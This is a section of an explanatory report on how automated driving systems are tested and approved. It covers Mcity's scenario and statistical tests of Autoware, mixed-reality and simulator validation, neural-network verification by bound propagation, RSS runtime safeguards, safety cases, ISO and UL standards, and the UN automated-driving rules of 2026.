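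### Mcity's two-part assessment

Mcity's assessment consists of the 14 scenarios, which Liu and colleagues call the Driver Licensing Test, and a statistical test called the Driving Intelligence Test. They applied both to Autoware in simulation, for daytime city driving in sunny or cloudy weather on roads with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit.

A system fails a licensing scenario if it crashes in any of the individual cases. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. These are some of the results:

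| Scenario | Cases | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 40 | 0 |
| Pedestrian at a marked crossing | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 26 |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 40 | 0 |
| Another vehicle joins the roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 | 51 |

Autoware's failures are more informative than the number of scenarios it passed. It stopped for pedestrians at marked crossings but often hit them elsewhere. In one low-risk case, a pedestrian was initially 14.7 m away, but Autoware didn't brake until it was very close, and then at no more than 2.5 m/s². Across all 14 scenarios, it passed 499 of 723 cases, or 69%. That figure doesn't predict its success rate on the road, because the researchers deliberately included more difficult cases than real traffic would.

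The licensing test also places the system in a dangerous position, so it doesn't show whether the system would have got there by itself. A careful driver avoids many cut-ins by staying out of other vehicles' blind spots. The statistical test can measure this avoidance because the system drives complete laps of a simulated Mcity in continuous traffic. The traffic model uses importance sampling to make dangerous behaviour more common.

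After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash once every 332 miles (535 km), about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The test also revealed faults that the licensing scenarios had not. For example, when another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to Autoware, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

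The estimated crash rate excludes laps on which the system got stuck, although a car that stops in a roundabout can cause a crash. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the test did not cover object detection, where Autoware uses most of its trained models. A complete system would probably crash more often. An end-to-end controller needs camera images, so it could not take the test in this form.

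Liu and colleagues also tried the licensing test on a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software, using dummies on robotic platforms. The car passed all ten cases, five in each of two scenarios. Ten passes in ten cases show only that the success rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration of the method, not a full assessment of the car.

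### Real cars in simulated traffic

In mixed-reality testing, a real car drives on a track among simulated road users. The simulation continually receives the car's position, so the virtual vehicles can react to it. Feng and colleagues used this method for their track tests, and Liu and colleagues used it for the statistical test. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, a virtual car ran a red light, and the real car braked but did not avoid the virtual collision.

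Mixed-reality testing uses a real vehicle, as a track test does, but lets testers stage dangerous events as safely as in simulation. Urtasun (2025) argues in *The ultimate driving test for AI* that ordinary track tests are slow to set up, hard to repeat exactly and limited to a few props. Her company, Waabi, develops self-driving lorries and has made mixed reality a central part of its testing.

The parts of the driving system that a test covers depend on how the controller receives data about the virtual vehicles. Feng and colleagues sent the vehicles' positions to the car by radio, which bypassed its cameras and lidar. Waabi instead alters the lorry's camera and lidar data in real time, so the whole system has to respond, including object detection. Urtasun says the altered data is realistic enough for the software to treat as real, but gives no measurements to support this.

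Mixed reality also adds a delay that does not exist on the road. The delay averaged 33 milliseconds in Feng and colleagues' system, during which a car at 30 m/s travels about one metre. That distance matters little in most situations but could change the outcome of a near miss.

### How testers check a simulator

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses "reality gap" for any difference between something simulated and its real counterpart. A simulator can be accurate in one respect and poor in another, so testers need to check each part separately:

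| What must match | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Recreate a real drive and compare how the controller responds to real and simulated images |
| Vehicle movement | Give both cars the same commands and compare their paths, speeds and forces |
| Software and timing | Run the software on the vehicle's own computer and compare delays and outputs |
| Other road users | Compare speeds, gaps, near misses and crashes with recorded traffic |

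How closely a simulator must match reality depends on the purpose of the test. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing sensors or hardware timing. Practitioners mentioned reflections and materials as common sources of difference. They also said they compress trained models before installing them in vehicles. Compression may change how a model behaves, so they repeat the simulation tests afterward.

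The most direct check is to run the same test in different settings and see whether the same failures occur. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) did this with a small indoor vehicle, using pure simulation, two methods that combine real and simulated elements, and fully real tests. The study identified conditions under which failures in one setting did not carry over to another. Simulators can also give different results for the same scenario, so testers should repeat each run before attributing a difference between settings to the reality gap.

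Checking simulated traffic is especially hard because crashes are rare. Drivers in standard traffic models are designed not to crash, so Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a vehicle, signal or sign for a while. The resulting traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The types and locations of crashes also matched well. But the researchers had adjusted the chances of error to fit those records, so the match does not independently confirm the model. Predicting the crashes in a city whose data they had not used would be a stronger test.

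A model can match ordinary driving very well and still be badly wrong about crashes. Suppose drivers take an average of 1 second to brake, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. One simulator uses a normal distribution for these times and another uses a log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation:

| | Normal | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions between 0.5 and 1.5 s | 90% | 92% |
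| Reactions slower than 2.5 s | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1,850 |

Comparing the two simulators with a few hundred ordinary reactions would probably not show which was right. But if crashes happen mainly when someone takes more than 2.5 seconds to react, their crash rates will differ by a factor of about 1,900. Ordinary comparisons can also miss errors in a simulator's physics. In the J-turn study, the simulated car followed nearly the same path as the real one in a gentle manoeuvre, although the simulator also produced forces that no tyre could generate.

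Some developers now use simulators that learn from large collections of recordings to generate video of the road. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes one that can run closed-loop tests. Its developers acknowledge that real recordings contain few collisions or emergency manoeuvres, so they added artificial examples from conventional simulators and other video generators. These examples give the model more crashes to learn from, but it may also learn the errors of the software that produced them. The developers reviewed the generated videos by hand, which can catch obvious mistakes but not a braking distance that is 10% too short.

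## Formal verification and runtime safeguards

Tests on a track or in a simulator show how a controller behaves in the situations testers chose. Two other methods can provide evidence about situations nobody tested. Before the car drives, engineers can use formal verification to calculate the full range of outputs a network could produce for a whole set of inputs. A runtime safeguard is a separate component in the car that checks the controller's decisions and overrides dangerous ones.

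### Bound propagation

To verify a network, engineers define a set of inputs mathematically, such as every image between a clear view and a foggy one. They then calculate a range that contains every possible output for those inputs and compare it with a safe limit. The usual method, bound propagation, carries the range of inputs through the network one layer at a time.

A toy network with two neurons shows how this works. Its input s is the density of fog, from 0 (clear) to 1 (thick), and its output y is a steering error in degrees. Each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on, a rule called ReLU:

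h₁ = max(0, s)

h₂ = max(0, 2s − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the error must stay within 0.6° in either direction. Tests in clear air and in thick fog both give an error of exactly 0. The simplest way to cover the densities in between is:

1. s lies between 0 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
2. 2s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.

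This range is correct but too wide to prove that the network is safe. The third step combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, although no single fog density produces both. Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input, by enclosing its output between two straight lines. For any x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. Putting 2s − 1 in place of x shows that h₂ lies between s − 0.5 and s. Since h₁ = s,

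s − s ≤ y ≤ s − (s − 0.5), or 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5

The error therefore stays within 0.6° at every fog density. It reaches 0.5° at s = 0.5, which neither test would have revealed. If the limit were 0.4°, the network would pass both tests but be unsafe at some fog densities between them.

The straight lines happen to give the exact range here. In larger networks, the calculated range is usually wider than the true one and never narrower. A calculated range inside the limit proves safety, but if it extends past the limit, the calculation may only have been too coarse, and engineers can divide the inputs into smaller sets and calculate a tighter range for each.

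### Large networks and camera images

Exact verification quickly becomes impractical as neural networks grow. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that an exact method could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. Their method, CROWN, uses linear bounds and handled a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute.

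Verification tools have improved since then, but current driving models are still far too large for them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe test problems based on vision transformers, a common type of image network. The designers of the problems cut the networks to at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible, and the smaller networks classified only about 60% of small photographs correctly. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

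A bound on one steering command also doesn't show where the car will end up. Engineers have to analyze the whole loop, because each command changes the car's position and therefore the next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem of this kind, in which a cruise controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and takes five numbers as input, such as speed and distance.

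If the controller uses a camera, the calculation also has to cover every image the car might see from every position it might reach. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image from the car's position. A wide range of positions still produces a wide range of images, so the bounds on the controller's actions are loose. The proof covers only generated images, so it applies to a real car only to the extent that those images match what its camera would record.

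### Verifying steering in CARLA

Ghalan and colleagues applied bound propagation to four small steering networks in the CARLA simulator. Two drove on a motorway loop and two on a main urban road with tighter bends. For each road, the researchers trained one network only in clear conditions and the other in a mix of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. Each network steered using a single front camera, while conventional software held the speed at 20 mph (8.94 m/s).

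The simulated lane was 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m. A centred car had (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m, or 2.19 ft, to spare on each side, and a lap failed if the car strayed further than that from the centre.

To describe the bad conditions mathematically, the researchers captured pairs of images from exactly the same camera position, one clear and one in fog, for example. They then blended them:

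image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear)

Here s sets the amount of fog, from 0 for the clear image to 1 for full fog. The calculation has to cover the range of only one number at each position, instead of thousands of pixels. Many earlier studies let every pixel vary independently, but a range wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could produce.

The researchers also had to convert the 0.668 m into a limit on steering. If the wheels point δ radians away from the correct angle, the car turns at a rate of vδ/L, where v is its speed and L is the distance between its axles. After t seconds, it points vδt/L away from the lane's direction and moves sideways at v²δt/L. Adding up that movement over T seconds gives a sideways distance of

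y = v²T²δ / (2L)

Setting y to 0.668 m and solving for δ gives the tolerance:

δ = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians, or 0.84°

The researchers assume that an error lasts 1.85 seconds before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane.

They compared this tolerance with the average steering error over a whole lap, because brief errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. However, an average can hide a dangerous error. On the main road, they calculated the error at 133 points, about 14 m apart. By their own formula, an error of ten times the tolerance that lasted from one point to the next would take the car well out of its lane, but it would add less than a tenth of the tolerance to the average.

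The table compares the calculation with the results of driving each network in each condition. It leaves out clear conditions, where the error is zero by definition.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear-trained | Passed, certified | Failed, not certified | Failed, not certified |
| Motorway, mixed-trained | Passed, certified | Passed, certified | Passed, certified |
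| Main road, clear-trained | Failed, not certified | Failed, not certified | Failed, not certified |
| Main road, mixed-trained | Passed, not certified | Passed, not certified | Passed, certified |

The two agreed in 10 of the 12 cases. The agreement on the motorway is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the 1.85 seconds to fit the point at which cars there began to leave the lane. They kept the same value for the main road. The motorway results did not depend on the exact value, since they held across a range spanning a factor of 1.7.

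In both disagreements, the calculation did not certify a network that had stayed in its lane in simulation. It allows the fog or darkness to vary from point to point in the worst possible pattern, whereas each simulated drive used one strength throughout. No drive at a single strength exceeded the tolerance, but the worst patterns reached about 1.2 times the tolerance. Simulating every pattern of ten strengths at 133 points would take 10¹³³ drives. The calculation covered all of these patterns, and every strength in between, in a few minutes.

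The study also found signs of failures between the tested conditions. On the main road, the clear-trained network's average error was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun, so it would have passed certification on those images alone. At intermediate strengths, the error rose to 1.01 times the tolerance in fog and 1.87 times in low sun.

Ghalan and colleagues argue that this explains why the car left its lane on every lap in those two conditions. But they drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated average was within the tolerance, so something else must have caused the departures. One possibility is a large error in a single bend, which would not show in the average. They call the evidence for failures at intermediate strengths preliminary and plan to test it by driving.

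Those intermediate images are blends, and an even blend of a clear image and a night-time one does not show what dusk looks like. The researchers had earlier tried a mathematical model of fog. Its images closely resembled CARLA's, but the network reacted much more strongly to them. The network could likewise react differently to a blend than to real thin fog. Rain did not fit the method because CARLA draws it with a random element.

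The study therefore supports only the conclusion that bound propagation can provide useful information about how a small network steers at 20 mph in a simulator. The largest of the four networks had about 102,000 neurons, and none of them had to brake, change lanes or respond to other road users.

### Checking decisions while the car drives

A runtime safeguard avoids the problem of network size because engineers do not have to prove anything about the learned controller. At each moment, the safeguard checks the controller's proposed action. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) expresses the rule as

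action = the proposed action, if it passes the check; otherwise, the fallback action

A runtime check can monitor a learned controller and switch to a fallback when the controller's output would be unsafe. Engineers often call this a simplex architecture. If the check and the fallback are simple enough, engineers can verify both by established methods, whatever the learned controller does.

Some companies already combine a learned controller with a separate safety system. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes a driver assistance system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs an end-to-end network in parallel with a conventional safety system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's checker is itself based on AI, which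 may help it interpret complicated scenes but makes it harder to verify than a short list of rules.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of rules for checking at runtime whether a car is driving safely. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driving technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its rules include not hitting another car from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. RSS expresses these rules as formulas that a computer can check from current speeds and distances.

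The rule for following another car starts from the worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, from speed v_f. The car behind is travelling at v_r and takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may even be accelerating at a. It then brakes at b_min or harder. Until it stops, it covers

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min)

The first two terms are the distance covered before braking, and the third is the braking distance from the higher speed. The front car covers v_f² / (2b_max) before it stops. To avoid a collision, the gap has to be at least the difference:

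d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies a software version of RSS, suggests starting values of ρ = 1 s, a = 3.5 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². For two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h),

d = 30 + 1.75 + 140.3 − 56.3 ≈ 116 m

That is more than twice the 54 m that a common German rule of thumb would give. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

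| Change to the assumptions | Minimum gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 116 m |
| The rear car does not accelerate before braking | 86 m |
| The rear car brakes at 8 m/s², as hard as the front car | 46 m |
| The front car can brake at 12 m/s² | 135 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², for example on ice | 256 m |

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within ρ seconds, at b_min or harder, until the gap is safe again. It can hit the front car only after the gap falls below d, and when the gap first becomes that small, the rear car still has enough room to stop in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this argument to prove that a car that always follows the rule will never hit the one in front, if the assumptions hold. A computer can therefore check immediately whether the car can still avoid a future collision with the one in front.

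Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because on a busy motorway with cars on all sides, no action can ensure that nobody will drive into it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and fallback planners

RSS checks a plan, but a safeguard can also check whether the controller's input is unlike its training data. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reviews several methods, including one that uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and then rebuild ordinary driving images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, that image is probably unlike the ones it was trained on.

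The difficulty is deciding how unfamiliar an image must be to trigger an alarm. A detector that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If only one in 1,000 ordinary images triggers a false alarm, the car gets 36 an hour. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector misses more unfamiliar images.

Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of danger. The learned models in *Fail2Drive* coped well with an unusual crowd on the pavement, while a controller can make a serious mistake at an ordinary junction. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking instead whether a vision-language model's planned path matches its own written description of the manoeuvre. This can catch a model that describes stopping but plans to continue, though not one that overlooks a pedestrian in both the description and the plan.

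When a safeguard rejects a plan, it needs a replacement. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that looks for a recovery path, checks it and monitors the car as it follows the path. If no path passes the check, the car brakes cautiously. This braking does not have to pass the same check, so the system provides the least assurance when every other option has failed. A full fallback planner would have to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which may mean driving on to a safe place to stop.

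### Properties that nobody specified

A proof covers only the property engineers wrote down. A proof that a network keeps to its lane in fog provides no evidence that it will stop for a child in that lane. Even a carefully written property can leave out an important case.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found such a case in the RSS following rule. The original formula compares where the two cars stop, and the proof assumes that the front car can brake harder. Suppose instead that a car travelling at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s², while a loaded lorry ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 3 m/s². If both start braking at the same time, the car needs 56 m to stop and the lorry 67 m, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the car gains 10 m on the lorry before their speeds match. If the initial gap were less than 10 m, the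 car would hit the lorry while both were still moving. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover this case.

Supporters of formal methods can reply that tests have the same weakness, since testers also check only what they thought of. A written property at least lets other people look for what is missing, as Koopman and colleagues did. A simple property can also catch errors with unforeseen causes. For example, a rule that the car must always be able to stop within the clear road ahead applies whether the controller has misread a sign or learned a false association with traffic cones.

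### When the safeguard cannot see the hazard

To apply RSS, a car needs the positions and speeds of other vehicles. If this information comes from the same cameras and detection software that the controller uses, one missed object can cause both the controller and the RSS check to fail. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames of recorded traffic. A following-distance rule would not have reacted, because the software had detected no vehicle in the lane.

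The usual remedy is to give the car a second, separate way of detecting objects. Mobileye uses one detection system based on cameras and another based on lidar and radar. If each misses one critical object in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same object only once in 100 million. However, some conditions, such as heavy spray from a lorry, could cause both systems to miss the same object. If this happened for one object in a million, both would miss about 100 times as many objects as they would if their errors were independent.

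Separate sensors help a great deal, but developers need to measure how often both systems fail together. Mobileye handles detection errors statistically and uses RSS only for driving decisions, so its goal of causing no crashes through bad decisions does not cover crashes caused by detection errors.

### When an override is dangerous

A safeguard can also cause a crash by intervening when it should not. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* describes a nonexistent object that the software detected for 24 frames, long enough for moderate braking to slow the car considerably. On a motorway, such braking could surprise the driver behind. Uber suppressed braking in its test cars because of false alarms like this, and the suppression contributed to the Tempe crash.

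A very cautious rule creates a different problem. If a car leaves a 116 m gap on a busy motorway, other drivers will move into it, and the car will have to slow down each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this trade-off and want regulators to set the assumptions. However, a larger gap lets the car start braking earlier and more gently.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into smaller sets of conditions, each with its own assumptions. A car could then leave a gap of 116 m on a dry road and 256 m on ice, instead of always leaving the longer gap. But it has to recognise the ice before it needs to brake, so the proof depends on correctly identifying the conditions.

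### Combining these methods with testing

Formal verification helps testers decide what to test. If a calculation suggests that a network steers badly in fog of 40% strength, testers can drive in that fog instead of choosing fog strengths at random. A proof about a simple safeguard can also supply some of the prior confidence used in conservative Bayesian inference.

A safeguard, like a safety driver, lowers the crash rate by catching a share c of the controller's dangerous errors. Unlike the driver, the safeguard stays in the car when the company starts driverless service, so the company can count the errors the safeguard catches towards a road safety claim.

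The share c is also easier to measure for software than for people. Engineers can give the safeguard thousands of dangerous plans in simulation and then repeat some of them on a closed course. Catching 2,995 independent errors in a row would support a catch rate of 99.9% for errors of that kind. For this estimate to hold, the staged errors have to resemble the controller's real ones, and the safeguard has to rely on its own sensors. If the simulator supplies the exact positions of other road users, c will look higher than it is.

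Testers should also record every time the safeguard intervenes during an ordinary closed-course test. A pass with no interventions provides almost no evidence about how well the safeguard works. If the safeguard intervened several times, the controller made several plans that failed the check, even though the car completed the course.

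## Safety cases, standards and approval rules

A safety case is a structured argument that explains how evidence such as track results, simulated drives and a safeguard's catch rate fits together to support a claim of road safety. Without that explanation, the evidence does not establish the claim. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms wrote safety cases long before developers of automated vehicles did. Whether anyone can require a developer to show its safety case depends on where the car will drive.

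### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis by day, in dry weather, on the mapped streets of one city, at up to 50 km/h. Its main claim is that this version of the software, in this vehicle, will cause fewer than one injury crash per million kilometres. The company divides that allowance among the ways an injury crash could happen:

| Sub-claim | Allowance per million km | Main evidence | Assumption that could defeat it |
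|---|---|---|---|
| The car avoids people who step into its path | 0.2 | Recordings, simulation, track tests | Test pedestrians are as hard to detect as real ones |
| The car handles conflicts with vehicles and cyclists | 0.5 | Simulation, supervised road driving | Simulated drivers react like drivers in this city |
| The car stays safe when equipment fails | 0.1 | Fault analysis, fault injection on a track | Main and backup sensors rarely fail together |
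| Situations outside these groups rarely injure anyone | 0.2 | Supervised road driving | The streets will not change much |

Take the sub-claim about pedestrians. Recordings show that someone steps out close enough to require hard braking about once per 2,000 km, or 500 times per million kilometres. If every collision causes an injury, the car can hit someone in at most

0.2 / 500 = 1 in 2,500 encounters

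About 7,500 simulated encounters without a collision would support a collision rate below about 1 in 2,500 at 95% confidence, using the zero-failure bound. The company then stages 60 of the same encounters on a track with dummies, and the car stops every time.

On their own, 60 clean runs support a success rate of only about 95%. That rate is consistent with 24 injury crashes per million kilometres, about 120 times the allowance. The track runs are more useful as a check on the simulator. If the real car brakes as early and as hard as the simulated one, the company has more reason to rely on the 7,500 simulated encounters.

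In a safety case, a "defeater" is a reason why the argument might fail even though its evidence is correct. Suppose the dummies and simulated pedestrians were all adults, but one in ten people who step out on real roads is a child. If the car meets 50 such children per million kilometres and hits one in 50, it will hit one child per million kilometres. That is enough to make the main claim false, even though every track result was accurate. The company would have to fix the problem and test with child dummies, remove streets where children are likely to step out from the operational design domain (ODD), or withdraw the claim.

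Dividing a claim into parts also reduces confidence in the whole. If the company has 95% confidence in each of the four limits, it can guarantee only 80% confidence that all four hold. To guarantee 95% overall, it needs 98.75% for each, which raises the number of simulated pedestrian encounters from 7,500 to about 11,000. The last sub-claim is the hardest to support because it concerns situations that nobody has described.

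### What the standards cover

Engineers do not have to work out the contents of a safety case from nothing. Five standards are particularly relevant:

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Dangerous limitations of a working system, and foreseeable misuse | Faults, and any fixed limit on risk |
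| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The contents and upkeep of a safety case for a vehicle that drives without supervision | Required tests and pass marks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in vehicles, including their training data | A required level of accuracy |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design, verification and validation of a complete Level 3 or Level 4 system | Permission to put the system on the road |

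SAE J3018, the guidance for safety drivers, is narrower and concerns only supervised road tests.

ISO 26262 begins with hazards that a malfunction could cause. Engineers rate each one for the severity of the harm, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how easily people could prevent the harm. Together, the ratings set an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. For example, a fault that turns the steering unexpectedly might get the highest ratings for severity and exposure. If at least 90% of drivers could correct it, the result is level C. In a driverless car, nobody can correct it, so the result is level D.

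At level D of ISO 26262, the usual target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or per 5 billion km at 50 km/h. The target covers hardware that wears out or breaks, not driving decisions, so a developer can meet it and still have a learned controller that overlooks a pedestrian every week.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a system's limitations when nothing has broken. In the Tempe crash, for example, nothing had broken, but Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. The standard's term for a situation that exposes such a limitation is "triggering condition". In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person walking across the road away from a crossing.

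The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Known hazardous scenarios suit a closed course, where engineers can stage one, change the system and stage it again. Engineers have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by driving on public roads or varying simulations at random. Each one they find becomes a known scenario that they can work on.

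Engineers can use Good–Turing estimation to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a type they have not yet recorded. If 10,000 recorded encounters include 50 types that appeared only once, that chance is about 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%. The result depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into types, and most new types may be harmless. But if the estimate is still falling quickly as the company records more driving, it is probably too early to claim that unknown situations are rare.

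Philip Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which contains long lists of topics that a safety case has to address and common mistakes in reasoning about them. The standard also requires an independent assessment, and measurements that would reveal a false assumption after the vehicle enters service. Companies choose their own tests, so two of them can follow UL 4600 with very different amounts of evidence.

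### Why learned controllers fit these standards poorly

In traditional failure analysis, engineers list a car's parts and trace how each possible failure would affect the car. A brake pump, for example, can leak, jam or lose power. A learned controller has no comparable list of parts. When it fails to detect a child, none of its parameters has broken, and engineers usually cannot identify which ones were responsible.

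Requirements are also harder to write for learned perception than for a pump's output pressure, because nobody can fully specify how a child looks in every coat, posture and kind of light. The training data partly takes the place of that specification, so ISO/PAS 8800 treats data as something to engineer. Developers have to state what it should contain, look for gaps and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. A requirement such as "detect children at 50 m" becomes a required detection rate for children of particular heights in particular conditions, which has to be tested statistically.

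In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group responsible for automated driving rules consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan was concerned that people have limited insight into such a system's decisions, may be unable to reproduce them and may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. In November, a Chinese standards committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles, including one on testing end-to-end systems, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial list of the country's rules.

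Under a proposed explanation of the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer must analyse any collision that occurs during its own road tests or the assessor's tests. If the automated driving system (ADS) contributed, the manufacturer must show how it dealt with the cause before approval. With an end-to-end network, engineers may be able to add similar examples to the training data and see the failures stop without learning why they happened. Without knowing the cause, they would need many varied tests to show that the fix works beyond the original scene.

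A document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained model as a new version that must be validated and assessed again. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its data, training and model changes, which could avoid a new approval for each update. This would let companies correct faults sooner. But a company with excellent procedures can still train a worse model, so the Dutch approach would depend heavily on the company's own tests of each version.

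Where the law requires a system to have permission to drive, only a public authority can grant it. The ISO and UL standards come from private bodies, and an outside firm may certify that a company has followed them, but this certification is not legal approval. An authority may also approve a system without requiring a particular certificate. For example, the proposed UN guidance describes ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories, as relevant but does not require manufacturers to use an accredited laboratory.

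### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two instruments for automated driving systems at Level 3 and above. They share most of their technical content but differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains:

- **UN Regulation No. 185** comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals.
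- **Global Technical Regulation No. 26** comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can turn into national law.

Both require a safety management system, the procedures a company uses to find and control risks from design until the vehicles leave service. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the draft global text required regular independent audits of this system, both internal and external. Such an audit examines the company as well as the car. At Uber before the Tempe crash, for example, an auditor could have asked who reviewed the recordings of safety drivers and how often.

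The manufacturer has to submit a safety case and support it with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. After approval, it has to monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. Each vehicle must record data that investigators can retrieve.

The rules set few numerical limits on driving. Sidley quotes draft requirements that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it try to reduce the severity of collisions it cannot avoid. The overall standard is a competent and careful human driver, but manufacturers have to explain what that means for their system, for example by modelling a reference driver or describing how such a driver would behave. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. An assessor therefore has to check the chosen benchmark as well as the system's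 performance against it, since a slow-reacting reference driver would be easy to match.

Under the guidance proposed in April 2026, the track test has a different purpose from an ordinary pass/fail test. The assessor chooses scenarios based on the ODD, the system's design and the claims in the safety case. The tests can take place within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and some can be virtual. In the taxi example, an assessor who noticed that every test pedestrian was an adult could ask for a child dummy. The assessor could also drive the car towards rain to see whether it detects the limit of its dry-weather ODD. The tests would still cover only a few situations, but the assessor could choose ones that test the weakest parts of the safety case.

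Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One reason is that the shared text has to work both in Europe, where authorities approve vehicles before sale, and in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own.

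The European Commission explained in its 2022 regulation that automated driving systems are so complex that tests need support from the manufacturer's own safety documentation. A single list of tests also would not suit both a robotaxi for one city and a lorry for motorways, because they face different hazards. If developers knew the list in advance, they could train their controllers to pass it, much as a controller can learn one arrangement of cones.

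### What the UN rules leave unsettled

Relying on judgement makes the assessor's competence very important. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom's representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting approval. Countries that recognise the approval therefore depend on how carefully the granting authority read the safety case, whereas the result of a fixed braking test depends less on the assessor.

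The United Kingdom has since listed mismatches between the requirements and the assessment provisions of Regulation No. 185. Some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement, and some requirements have no specific assessment provision, so an assessor could have no agreed way to check whether a manufacturer meets them.

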